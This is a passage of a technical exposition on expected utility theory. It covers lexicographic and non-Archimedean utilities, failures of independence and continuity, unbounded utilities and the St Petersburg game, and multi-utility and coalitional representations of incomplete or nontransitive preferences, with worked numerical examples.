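Fishburn regrets that this condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, but such a list is easy to turn into scores. The score of a lottery p is the sum of 1/2ⁿ for every zₙ that is no better than p, plus another 1/2ⁿ for every zₙ that is strictly worse than p. If p ≻ q, then p's score includes every term in q's score and at least one more, from the lottery z that lies between them. Only p's score includes the first term for z if z is better than q, or the second if z is indifferent to q.

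In the death example, any lottery between H(d) and L(d) must have a chance of death of exactly d. The list would need a separate entry for every d, so it could not be countable.

Scores can also fail to exist when there are only two outcomes, winning and losing. Suppose someone dislikes suspense, so she prefers a chance of winning that is further from ½, and breaks ties in favour of the higher chance. She ranks a 70% chance of winning just above a 30% chance, with nothing in between, and does the same with 71% and 29% and every other such pair. Her ranking therefore has uncountably many gaps, so no scores can represent it. This example is a version of one of Fishburn's about numbers between −1 and 1. Unlike the death rule, her ranking also violates independence, because she prefers a sure win to a sure loss but prefers a sure loss to an even chance of winning.

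The economist Gerard Debreu's notion of continuity is easier to recognise than order density. It requires that, for every lottery p, the lotteries at least as good as p form a closed set, and so do the lotteries at most as good as p. Debreu's 1954 theorem implies that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes has continuous scores. The death rule isn't continuous. A lottery that gives a 1/n chance of death and otherwise the prize is worse than nothing happening, for every n, but as n grows these lotteries approach the prize for certain, which is better than nothing happening.

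Scores for a continuous ranking can still jump needlessly. Suppose someone ranks sums from $0 to $2 by size, and we score each sum x as x up to $1 and as x + 1 above it. The scores jump at $1 although the ranking doesn't. Debreu's gap theorem (1964) removes such jumps. It lets us replace any scores with others that give the same ranking and in which both ends of every gap are the scores of actual options. In the example, no sum has a score of 2, the upper end of the gap, and scoring each sum x as x closes the gap.

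Scores exist under an even weaker form of continuity. *A utility representation theorem with weaker continuity condition* (Inoue, 2008) shows that with finitely many outcomes, the ranking only needs to be continuous along every straight line. Herstein and Milnor used the same continuity axiom, but Inoue's theorem does not require independence. The proof starts with countably many lotteries, chosen so that every lottery ranks between two of them. The ranking is continuous on the segment joining two such lotteries, so an earlier theorem of Eilenberg's gives scores on that segment. Any lottery that ranks between the segment's best and worst points is indifferent to some point on it and gets that point's score. Adding more segments extends the scores to all lotteries.

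An example of Inoue's shows that continuity along lines is a weaker condition. Let x and y be the chances of two of three outcomes, and let each lottery's score be 2x²y/(x⁴ + y²), or 0 if x and y are both 0. Along any straight line into the corner where x = y = 0, the score falls smoothly to 0. Along the curve y = x², the score stays at 1 and then drops to 0 at the corner. Under the weaker condition, a closed set of lotteries may have no best member. Fishburn points out that Jensen's continuity axiom, the one in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, does not guarantee scores without independence.

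### A ranked list of utilities

When independence holds and only continuity fails, most of expected utility theory survives. Nakamura credits Hausner with the first theory of this kind, in 1954. Hausner replaced the single utility function with a ranked list of them. A person compares two lotteries by their expected utility under the first function, uses the second only if the first gives an exact tie, and so on. For the death rule, two functions are enough:

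| | death | nothing | prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| first utility | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| second utility | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state that when there are finitely many outcomes, a ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence if and only if a list of expected utility functions represents it lexicographically. With m outcomes, the list needs at most m − 1 functions.

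The proof uses the difference vectors p − q, one for every strict preference p ≻ q. By independence, adding two of these vectors or multiplying one by a positive number gives another vector that points in a preferred direction, and no such combination gives zero. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives a utility function u₁ for which Σ u₁(z)·(p(z) − q(z)) is never negative for these vectors and is positive for at least one of them.

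If the sum is positive for all of them, u₁ is an ordinary expected-utility representation. Otherwise, we set aside the vectors with a positive sum. The remaining vectors lie in a space with fewer dimensions, so we can apply the theorem again to find u₂. The difference vectors start in a space of m − 1 dimensions, and each round removes at least one dimension, so the process ends after at most m − 1 rounds. If the preferences are continuous, one round is enough. In the death example, the first round leaves only comparisons between lotteries with equal chances of death, and the second round settles those.

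The functions on the list are less tightly fixed than an ordinary utility function. Besides changing the zero and unit of each, we can add any multiple of an earlier function to a later one, because the later function matters only when the earlier ones are tied. So the second utility assigned to death above could be any number.

One can also keep a single utility function and enlarge the number system. Let ε be a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. If death has utility −1, nothing has utility 0 and the prize has utility ε, then expected utility, calculated as usual, represents the death rule. Such number systems are usually called *non-Archimedean*. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* treats them and ranked lists as the two standard ways to represent discontinuous preferences. Rizza (2015) proves that utilities of this kind exist for the lexicographic ordering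 of the plane.

The economist John Chipman used ranked lists to describe investors. Blume and colleagues give the example of an investor who first minimises her chance of ruin and then, among portfolios with equal chances of ruin, maximises her expected wealth. Another investor might first maximise her chance of reaching a target level of wealth and then maximise her expected utility. Chipman proposed this to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

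The second function matters more when exact ties are more common. Many portfolios might have no chance of ruin, and the investor's second criterion decides between them. But if every action carries a slightly different risk of death, the person in the death example would never consider the prize. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* suggests reading ordinary expected utility as the top level of such a list. Indifference would then mean that a person doesn't care enough about a difference to give up any probability of the important things.

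Chipman showed that a lexicographic order on sequences of real numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking, even one that violates independence, though the sequences may have to be infinitely long. Without independence, the numbers in these sequences need not be expected utilities. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, keep independence and extend the lexicographic approach to incomplete rankings.

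### Scores that are not averages

If a ranking has real-valued scores but no expected-utility representation, independence must fail somewhere. The following rule shows how to find the place. A person gives $0 no points, $100 half a point and $500 one point. She scores a lottery by its expected points divided by one plus its chance of $0:

V = (½ × chance of $100 + chance of $500) / (1 + chance of $0).

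This is a simple case of weighted utility, in which outcomes have weights as well as utilities. Here $0 has twice the weight of the other outcomes. Chew and MacCrimmon developed the theory, and *Multiattribute Nonlinear Utility Theory* describes it as one of two new theories that weaken the independence axiom. The other, Fishburn's, also drops transitivity.

The rule is continuous and has a best and a worst outcome, so the first step is to find the only utilities that could represent it. Getting $100 for sure scores ½. A chance α of $500, with $0 otherwise, scores α/(2 − α), which equals ½ when α is ⅔. Any expected-utility representation would therefore give $100 a utility of ⅔, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $500 has utility 1.

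Mixing both lotteries equally with $0 turns the certain $100 into a 50% chance of $100, which scores 0.25/1.5, or about 0.167. It turns the ⅔ chance of $500 into a ⅓ chance, which scores 0.2. She was indifferent before the mixing but now prefers the chance of $500, so independence fails here. Lowering the original ⅔ chance to 60% produces a strict reversal. She prefers a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $500 (0.5 against 0.429), but after the same mixing she prefers a 30% chance of $500 to a 50% chance of $100 (0.176 against 0.167).

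In the triangle of lotteries, let x be the chance of $0 and y the chance of $500. The lotteries with score k satisfy

y = 2k − 1 + (2k + 1)x.

This is a straight line, as under expected utility, but its slope depends on k. The slope is 1 at the $0 corner, 2 at the $100 corner and 3 at the $500 corner. All the lines meet outside the triangle, at the point x = −1, y = −2, and spread across the triangle from there. This is an example of the fanning out that Machina describes.

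The formula also shows which mixtures violate independence. The score of a mixture of p and r is an average of their scores, with each lottery weighted in proportion to its share × (1 + its chance of $0). Suppose p and q have equal scores. Mixing each with r keeps their scores equal if p and q have the same chance of $0, or if r has the same score as they do. Otherwise, independence fails. The ⅔ chance of $500 has a ⅓ chance of $0, so it gets more weight in the mixture than the certain $100 does, and the bad third lottery lowers its score less.

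For a rule with more outcomes, one can search for the failure by repeating the substitution step in the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. One starts with a lottery that the rule and the candidate utilities rank differently, and replaces each outcome in turn with the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the rule treats as equally good. At least one replacement must change the lottery's score, and that replacement violates independence.

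Indifference curves can also bend. Suppose an investor scores a lottery by its expected dollars minus one hundredth of its variance. A coin toss between $100 and $300 has a mean of 200 and a variance of 10,000, so it scores 100, the same as $100 for certain. Mixing these two lotteries equally gives a 75% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $300, with a mean of 150 and a variance of 7,500, so the mixture scores only 75. Independence requires an investor who is indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two. This investor instead prefers $100 for certain to the mixture, even though the mixture never pays less than $100 and might pay $300, which is a good reason to distrust the scoring rule.

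The two examples suggest testing how the person ranks a coin toss between two lotteries that she finds equally good. If she finds the toss better or worse than both, her indifference curves bend. If she always finds such a toss as good as either lottery, the curves are straight, and any violation must come from mixing each of the two with a third lottery that is better or worse than they are.

### Lotteries with infinitely many prizes

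Fishburn's version of the theorem allows infinitely many outcomes, but each lottery can give positive probability to only finitely many of them. One of his exercises shows that, under this restriction, the axioms don't require utilities to be bounded. A person's utility could be, for example, the number of dollars she wins, or its logarithm. Unbounded utilities become a problem when lotteries can have infinitely many possible prizes.

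The standard case is Nicholas Bernoulli's St Petersburg gamble, a coin game that pays $1, $2, $4 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Its expected value in dollars is infinite, but if a prize of x dollars has a utility of log₂ x, its expected utility is only 1, the same as a certain $2. If the prizes are instead $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each prize then adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit, because we can choose prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on.

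She might rank the new game above every lottery with a finite expected utility, and treat all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good. These preferences violate continuity. The game is better than $16, and $16 is better than $4, but every mixture of the game and $4 has infinite expected utility and so is better than $16. They also violate independence. The game is better than $4, so a coin toss between the game and itself should be better than a coin toss between the game and $4. But both have infinite expected utility, so she is indifferent.

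Or she might give the game some finite score. Suppose that her ranking covers all such lotteries and satisfies the four axioms. Suppose also that it respects a form of dominance, so that a lottery is at least as good as y if all its prizes are, and at most as good as y if all its prizes are. By Herstein and Milnor's theorem, the score of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its parts, so we can split the game after n tosses. The first n prizes contribute n to its score. The rest of the game has probability 1/2ⁿ and pays at least the next prize, whose utility is 2ⁿ⁺¹, so by dominance it contributes at least 2. The game's score must therefore be at least n + 2 for every n, so it can't be finite.

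So if a ranking covers every lottery of this kind and satisfies the axioms and dominance, its utilities must be bounded. Bounded utilities also have odd consequences. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $10 million has utility 0.99, and no prize has utility above 1. Then she prefers $10 million for certain to a 98% chance of any prize, however large, with $0 otherwise. The alternative is to keep utilities unbounded and rank only the lotteries with finite expected utility. Mixtures of these lotteries also have finite expected utility, so the axioms can hold, but the game stays unranked.

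Bounded utilities are not sufficient either. Suppose a wheel pays any amount between $0 and $1, all equally likely. A person scores each lottery by its expected dollars plus the probability that a spin of the wheel determines the prize. The score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of the lotteries in it, so her ranking satisfies all four axioms. For lotteries with finitely many prizes, her score is the expected dollars. But the wheel scores 0.50 + 1 = 1.50, so she prefers it to a certain $1, even though it never pays more than $1.

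Dominance rules out any score for the wheel other than its expected value of 50 cents. We can divide the wheel into 100 arcs so that the prizes on each arc are within a cent of each other. Dominance requires the score of each arc to lie between the scores of its lowest and highest prizes, so the score of the wheel must be within a cent of its expected value. Using more arcs makes this margin as small as we like, so the score must be exactly 50 cents.

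### Matching the failure to a cause

The table applies to rankings that are complete and transitive.

| What you find | Example | What fails | What can represent the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence holds, but no gain makes up for a tiny extra risk | Least chance of death, then best chance of a prize | Continuity; no real-valued scores exist | A ranked list of expected utilities, at most m − 1 for m outcomes |
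| Scores exist, and a coin toss between two equally good lotteries is better or worse than both | Mean minus a share of the variance | Independence; indifference curves bend | The scores, without averaging over outcomes |
| Scores exist and such tosses make no difference, but mixing both lotteries with a third does | Expected points divided by one plus the chance of $0 | Independence; indifference lines are straight but not parallel | Weighted utility, in this example |
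| Independence fails, and uncountably many pairs have nothing ranked between them | Least suspense, then best chance of winning | Independence and order density; no real-valued scores exist | A lexicographic order on sequences of numbers |
| Lotteries with finitely many prizes fit, but another has infinite expected utility | The coin game with squared prizes | Bounded utility | Expected utility, with bounded utilities or fewer lotteries |
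| Expected utilities are finite, but a lottery is ranked above its best prize | A bonus for spinning the wheel | Dominance | Scores that average over mixtures but not over all prizes |

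## Representing incomplete or nontransitive preferences by several utility functions

The rankings in the last two sections covered every pair of lotteries, but people often have no view about how two lotteries compare. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called the completeness axiom "very dubious". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic theory without it.

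Suppose someone prefers more money to less but can't decide how much risk to take to get it. On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $500 has utility 1, she thinks $100 might have a utility of 0.5 or of 0.75. She weakly prefers one lottery to another only when its expected utility is at least as high on both scales. She prefers a sure $100 to a gamble that pays either $500 or nothing when the chance of winning is 50% or less, and she prefers the gamble when the chance is 75% or more. Between those values, she doesn't rank the two options.

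She prefers a 61% chance to a 60% chance but doesn't rank either one against the $100. She isn't indifferent, because if she were indifferent between the $100 and each gamble, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two gambles.

### One utility or a set of utilities

Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever a person strictly prefers it, and gives the two equal expected utilities whenever the person is indifferent between them. In the example, giving $100 a utility of 0.6 does this.

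With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists for every transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a weak continuity axiom. The axiom says that if every mixture of p and r with a positive share of p is better than q, then q is not better than r. With infinitely many outcomes, the result can fail. According to *Representation of strongly independent preorders by sets of scalar-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017), Aumann found a counterexample in a space of uncountable dimension, and Kannai found one in 1963 in a space of countably infinite dimension.

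A person can safely choose by maximising a single function of this kind, because she will never prefer another lottery on the menu to the one that maximises it. But the function also ranks pairs that she leaves unranked, such as $100 and a 55% chance of $500. If $100 has a utility of 0.6, the function ranks it above the gamble. Someone who knew only the function couldn't tell which of its rankings were hers.

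Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, asked when a set of utility functions can represent a ranking of lotteries that may be incomplete. In such a multi-utility representation, a person weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. For finitely many outcomes, a ranking has such a representation if and only if it is transitive, ranks every lottery as at least as good as itself, and satisfies independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if pₙ is at least as good as qₙ for every n, and the sequences converge to p and q, then p is at least as good as q. The theorem also covers some infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money from $0 to $500.

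### The cone of preferred directions

The proof for finitely many outcomes is geometric. It uses a set C that consists of all non-negative multiples of the difference vectors p − q for which p is weakly preferred to q. Aumann introduced this construction.

C contains everything there is to know about the ranking, because whether she weakly prefers p to q depends only on whether p − q is in C. To see this, suppose that p − q = λ(r − s), where λ is positive and she weakly prefers r to s. Rearranging gives p + λs = q + λr. Dividing by 1 + λ turns both sides into lotteries:

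[1/(1+λ)]p + [λ/(1+λ)]s = [1/(1+λ)]q + [λ/(1+λ)]r.

By independence, the lottery on the right is at least as good as the one with s in place of r. So the mixture of p and s is at least as good as the mixture of q and s in the same proportion. By independence, we can remove s from both, so p is at least as good as q.

Transitivity makes C closed under addition. If r₁ is at least as good as s₁, and r₂ as s₂, then

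½r₁ + ½r₂ ≿ ½s₁ + ½r₂ ≿ ½s₁ + ½s₂,

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". The difference between the first and last lotteries is half the sum of r₁ − s₁ and r₂ − s₂, so that sum is in C. The same argument works for other weights. A set that is closed under addition and under multiplication by non-negative numbers is a convex cone.

A utility function u gives each difference vector d the score Σ u(z)·d(z). The vectors with a score of at least zero form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. So u agrees with all her weak preferences exactly when its half-space contains C. If C is closed, then by the separating hyperplane theorem, every vector outside C is also outside some such half-space that contains C. Therefore, whenever she does not weakly prefer p to q, some utility function agrees with all her weak preferences but gives p a lower expected utility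 than q. The set of all utility functions that agree with her weak preferences therefore represents her ranking.

In the money example, the difference vectors lie in a plane. A move in the triangle of lotteries adds a to the chance of $0 and b to the chance of $500. If $100 has utility 0.5, the move does not lower expected utility when b ≥ a. If $100 has utility 0.75, the condition is b ≥ 3a. Each condition defines a half-plane, and C is the wedge where they overlap. For the moves from A to B and from C to D in the Allais problem, b is 10a. Both moves are in the wedge, so she prefers B to A and D to C despite her indecision.

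A complete ranking with an expected-utility representation has a whole half-space as its cone, so one utility function is enough. The lexicographic rule from the previous section, which first minimizes the chance of death, gives a half-plane with half of its boundary line missing. No set of utilities can represent that rule, because an intersection of closed half-planes always includes its edges.

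The number of functions needed depends on the shape of the cone. With m outcomes and no two lotteries ranked as indifferent, a representation needs at least m − 1 functions, according to a 2017 preprint by McCarthy and colleagues. With four or more outcomes there is no upper limit, because the cone can be round, like an ice-cream cone, and each function's flat boundary then touches it along only one line. Countably many functions are still enough if their lines of contact come arbitrarily close to every line on the cone's surface. The preprint describes two countable sets of functions that represent the same round cone and have no function in common.

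More than one set of utilities can therefore represent the same ranking. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets do so exactly when they generate the same larger set by rescaling, adding constants, averaging and taking limits. In the money example, adding a function that gives $100 a utility of 0.6 would not change the ranking, because it is an average of the two already there. Adding one that gives $100 a utility of 0.8 would change it. She prefers a 78% chance of $500 to $100 for sure, but the new set would leave the two unranked.

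### Choosing from a menu

Someone who maximises only one utility function in the set may choose against her own preferences. The person in the example strictly prefers $100 to a 50% chance of $500, but the two have equal expected utility under the function that gives $100 a utility of 0.5. If she maximised that function, she could take the gamble.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, avoids this with a different representation. A person strictly prefers p to q exactly when every function in the set gives p a strictly higher expected utility, and is indifferent exactly when every function gives them equal expected utility. The set must be compact, which for finitely many outcomes means that it is bounded and includes its limits. Suppose it consists of all the functions that give $100 a utility from 0.5 to 0.75. She then prefers the $100 to any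 chance of $500 below 50%, but at exactly 50% she has no ranking. This violates the continuity axiom of Dubra and colleagues, because her preference holds at 49%, 49.9%, 49.99% and so on, but not at the limit of 50%. Evren shows that no ranking with both strict preferences and unranked pairs can satisfy that axiom and also have his representation.

In return, his representation makes choices easier to find. If a menu includes all the mixtures of its lotteries, then a lottery on it is unbeaten exactly when it maximises the expected utility of some function in the set. Without the mixtures, this can fail, as in a menu of these three lotteries:

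| Lottery | chance of $0 | chance of $100 | chance of $500 | expected utility if $100 has 0.5 | expected utility if $100 has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.715 |

She ranks none of the three pairs, so she prefers neither P nor Q to R. But a coin toss between P and Q has an expected utility of 0.60 on the first scale and 0.725 on the second, so it is better than R. Every function in her set must therefore give at least one of P and Q a higher expected utility than R. Choosing R can't maximise any of these functions, and Evren discusses a stricter notion of rational choice that excludes choosing it.

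### An objection to independence

She prefers the coin toss between P and Q to R, but prefers neither P nor Q to R. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) finds this pattern unacceptable when the coin decides between final outcomes. Under his axiom of Negative Dominance, a person who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

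His example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She does not rank giving up two oranges for four apples against keeping what she has, nor giving up two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the two trades brings her one apple and one orange on average. If one utility function counts apples and another counts oranges, the coin toss has higher expected utility than no trade under both functions. Yet she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

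When preferences are complete, Negative Dominance amounts to the uncontroversial principle that one lottery is at least as good as another if each of its outcomes is at least as good as every outcome of the other. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when the range of unranked outcomes is rich enough. He gives up independence and shows that replacing it with Negative Dominance yields a consistent theory.

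One can reply to Lederman's axiom if the consumer's preferences are incomplete because she hasn't yet made up her mind. Suppose she will eventually value an apple at w and an orange at 1 − w, for some w between 0 and 1. The coin toss is then worth w + (1 − w) = 1 more than no trade, whatever w is. So she knows in advance that she will favour the coin toss, even though she doesn't know which of the two trades she will favour. The reply is weaker, and the axiom harder to dismiss, if there is no rate for her to settle on.

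### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the result depends on how many there are and on the form of continuity assumed. The results below apply to lotteries that each give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes.

Herstein and Milnor's mixture continuity is slightly stronger than Aumann's axiom. It requires r to be at least as good as q whenever every mixture of p and r with a positive share of p is better than q. Every ranking with a multi-utility representation satisfies mixture continuity. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) prove that, for transitive rankings that satisfy independence, mixture continuity also guarantees a representation when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, which means there are countably many outcomes. In every space of uncountable dimension, some such ranking satisfies mixture continuity but has no representation.

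Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, also finds that the result depends on whether the set of outcomes is countable, using a continuity axiom about sequences. The axiom requires that if lotteries pₙ converge to p, lotteries qₙ converge to q, and pₙ is at least as good as qₙ for every n, then p is at least as good as q. Lotteries converge in this sense when their expected utility converges to that of the limit for every possible utility function. With countably many outcomes, a ranking in which each lottery is at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of utility functions if and only if it satisfies this axiom, transitivity and independence. For any uncountable set of outcomes, these conditions are not sufficient. This settled a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open.

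A counterexample from McCarthy and colleagues, adapted from a 1953 construction by Klee and translated here into lotteries, shows where countability matters. Suppose someone can get nothing, a brush, or a tin of paint in one of uncountably many shades, one for each number between 0 and 1. For any n different shades, consider the lottery that gives her the brush with probability n/(n+1) and otherwise one of the n tins, all equally likely. She prefers every such lottery to getting nothing. Apart from weakly preferring every lottery to itself, she has only these preferences and those that follow from them by independence and transitivity.

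She does not rank getting the brush against getting nothing. Each of her basic preferences is for a lottery that adds some chance of a tin, and those chances can't cancel when the preferences are added together. The change from nothing to the brush adds no chance of a tin, so it is outside her cone.

A multi-utility representation would therefore need a function that agrees with all her preferences but gives the brush a lower utility than getting nothing. Suppose there is such a function, with utility 0 for getting nothing and −d for the brush, where d > 0.

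1. For the lottery with n tins to be at least as good as nothing, those tins must have an average utility of at least nd.
2. For some number N, infinitely many shades have a utility below N. Otherwise we could list all the shades, starting with the finitely many below 1, then those below 2, and so on, and they would be countable.
3. Choose n of these shades, with n larger than N/d. Their average utility is below N and therefore below nd, which contradicts step 1.

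So every utility function that agrees with her preferences makes the brush at least as good as nothing, and no set of these functions can leave that pair unranked. If the shades were countable, some function that agrees with her preferences would make the brush worse than nothing. We could number the shades 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give shade k a utility of 2k and the brush a utility of −1. Any n different shades would have an average utility of at least n + 1, which is enough for the function to agree with her preferences.

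Her ranking satisfies mixture continuity because the lotteries on any one line segment involve only finitely many shades, so only finitely many of her basic preferences are relevant there. A cone generated by finitely many vectors is closed; *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) notes this for finite sets of options. Lotteries that approach the certain brush must involve more and more shades, so no single segment contains them all.

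The counterexample does not contradict the theorem of Dubra and colleagues because they test convergence only with continuous utility functions, so more sequences of lotteries converge. Under this test, the lotteries with n tins converge to the certain brush as n grows. Their continuity axiom would then require her to find the brush at least as good as nothing.

McCarthy and colleagues also found that mixture continuity and an axiom called countable domination together guarantee a representation in any dimension. One preference dominates another if some finite multiple of the first improvement is at least as great as the second. Countable domination requires a countable list of weak preferences such that every weak preference is dominated by one on the list. The paint ranking violates this axiom because each preference involves only finitely many shades, so a countable list of preferences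 must leave some shades out. The axiom is not necessary for a representation. McCarthy and colleagues left open whether it is enough to require closure under all limits, not only limits of sequences, when convergence is tested by all functions that average over mixtures.

### Coalitions of utilities

Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory*, show that independence still gives a representation by utility functions when preferences are not transitive, provided that each lottery is at least as good as itself. They group the functions into sets called coalitions, and interpret each function as one of a person's "selves". The person weakly prefers p to q exactly when every coalition contains a function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, that is, when no coalition unanimously finds q strictly better. Each coalition also contains all averages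 of its members, which does not affect whether it is unanimous.

If every coalition has one member, this is the multi-utility representation. If there is only one coalition, she weakly prefers p to q when at least one of its functions gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. She is then indifferent between lotteries that the multi-utility representation leaves unranked because it requires every function to agree. For example, if the coalition contains the two functions from the money example, which give $100 utilities of 0.5 and 0.75, she is indifferent between a 60% chance of $500 and a certain $100, because each is at least as good as the other under one of the functions. She is also indifferent between a 61% chance of $500 and the $100. But both functions give the 61% chance a higher expected utility than the 60% chance, so she prefers it, and her indifference is not transitive.

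Strict preference is still transitive in this case, a property called quasitransitivity. If both members prefer p to q, and both prefer q to r, then both prefer p to r. Acyclicity is weaker and rules out only strict cycles.

A complete ranking can lack even that. Suppose someone judges three potential partners as follows:

| | intelligence | looks | wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
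| Z | 0 | 2 | 1 |

She treats each column as a utility function and strictly prefers one lottery to another when at least two of the columns give it a higher expected utility. Each pair of columns is therefore a coalition. She prefers X to Y for intelligence and looks, Y to Z for intelligence and wealth, and Z to X for looks and wealth. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two has the higher expected utility in each column, so her ranking satisfies independence despite the cycle.

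In their working paper of the same title, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) give the following results for rankings that satisfy independence. Continuity means the same as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, and the results that use it require a compact space of outcomes.

| Other axioms | How the coalitions can be chosen |
|---|---|
| None | No restriction |
| Completeness | Any two share a member |
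| Completeness, continuity, acyclicity | All share a member |
| Completeness, continuity, quasitransitivity | There is only one |
| Continuity, transitivity | Each has only one member |
| Completeness, continuity, transitivity | There is only one, with one member |

Overlapping coalitions make a ranking complete. If she does not weakly prefer p to q, then every function in some coalition ranks q strictly above p. Every other coalition shares a member with this one, so it also contains a function that ranks q strictly above p. No coalition therefore has all its functions ranking p strictly above q, which means she weakly prefers q to p. In the partner example, any two coalitions have a column in common, but no column belongs to all three. For transitivity without continuity, Hara and colleagues could not find a usable restriction on the coalitions, though there is a version with lexicographic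 utilities.

### Why acyclicity gives a common utility

If some function w belongs to every coalition, a chain of strict preferences can't return to its start. In a complete ranking, each strict preference requires a unanimous coalition, which must include w, so the expected value of w falls at each step of the chain.

For the converse, suppose a complete and continuous ranking satisfies independence and has no strict cycle. The working paper first shows that no weighted average of difference vectors for strict preferences can be zero. If one were, there would be strict preferences of p₁ over q₁, p₂ over q₂ and so on up to pₖ over qₖ, with positive weights μ₁, …, μₖ that sum to one, such that

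μ₁p₁ + … + μₖpₖ = μ₁q₁ + … + μₖqₖ.

We start from the mixture on the left and replace p₁ with q₁. By independence, the new mixture is strictly worse. Replacing p₂ with q₂ makes it worse again, and so on. After k replacements we have the mixture on the right, which is the lottery we started with, so the steps form a strict cycle.

The Allais preferences for A over B and D over C show how this works. Given independence, they imply that a coin toss between A and D is better than one between B and D, which is better than one between B and C. But the first and last tosses are the same lottery, with a 45% chance of $0, a 50% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $500, so the preferences form a strict cycle of length two.

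So zero is outside the convex hull of the difference vectors for strict preferences. Completeness and continuity make this hull open, so a separating hyperplane gives a utility function w that assigns a positive score to every vector in it. Whenever one lottery is strictly preferred to another, w therefore gives it a strictly higher expected utility. But w needn't preserve indifference, so it has only half of the property Aumann wanted.

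The last step is to add w, and its averages with the existing members, to every coalition. If she weakly prefers p to q, each coalition already had a member that ranks p at least as high as q, and it still does. If she does not, then by completeness she strictly prefers q to p. In that case some coalition was unanimous in ranking q above p, and w ranks them the same way, so the enlarged coalition is unanimous too. The enlarged coalitions therefore represent the same preferences, and they all share w. The proof finds this common member by separation, without using an intersection theorem such as Helly's, which gives conditions for many convex sets to share a point.

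A common utility w is useful even though it doesn't determine the ranking. If someone with preferences of this kind can choose any lottery over a finite set of prizes, getting the prize with the highest w for certain is at least as good for her as every lottery, because a strictly better one would need a higher expected w. This would be obvious if her preferences were transitive, but Hara and colleagues found no way to prove it for acyclic preferences without their representation.

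They also apply the theorem to preference reversals, which Slovic and Lichtenstein first demonstrated in 1968. In these experiments, many people prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one but ask a lower price for the gamble they prefer. Here, a person's selling price for a gamble is the lowest sum above which she strictly prefers the money. If her strict preferences are transitive, any sum she prefers to her favored gamble is also one she prefers to the other gamble, so she can't ask less for the favored one.

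Acyclic preferences allow a reversal. Suppose gamble S pays $50 with probability 0.9, gamble L pays $200 with probability 0.2, and each pays $0 otherwise. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each gamble under three utility functions. Increasing utility functions can produce all of these values.

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | $40 | $20 | $10 |
| L | $30 | $10 | $30 |

Let the coalitions be {u, v} and {v, w}. She strictly prefers S to L because u and v agree on it. Her selling price for S is $20, since v and w both prefer any sum above $20 to S. Her selling price for L is $30, because each coalition contains a function that values L at $30. Her strict preferences contain no cycles, because v belongs to both coalitions. She also always prefers more money to less.

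Hara and colleagues conclude that a preference reversal need not violate any axiom of expected utility except transitivity. Their construction shows that nontransitive preferences could explain reversals, but not that they explain the choices people made in the experiments. They cite several papers from the 1980s that trace reversals to a failure of independence, and two later experiments whose results suggest that this failure is not the full explanation.

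## Testing a finite list of choices

A short list of choices can satisfy independence only because the person never compared the lotteries that the axiom relates. The Allais choices are one example. In Allais's original problem the prizes are $1 million and $5 million, but the probabilities are the same as in the version with $100 and $500. In the order $0, $1 million, $5 million, the difference vectors are therefore again

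(−0.01, 0.11, −0.10) and (0.01, −0.11, 0.10).

The difference vectors of the two choices sum to zero, so no utilities can give both of them a positive score. Independence doesn't apply to the two choices directly, because mixing two lotteries with a third shortens their difference vector, and these two vectors have the same length.

The third lottery may not exist even when the lengths differ. Suppose someone prefers a 50% chance of $1 million to a lottery with a 20% chance of $1 million and a 20% chance of $5 million. Her difference vector is (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2). She also turns down $1 million for certain in favour of an 85% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which gives (0.05, −0.15, 0.10). The second vector is −½ times the first, so no utilities fit both preferences. But getting from one pair to the other by mixing would require a lottery that pays $1 million with probability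 1.5 and nothing with probability −0.5.

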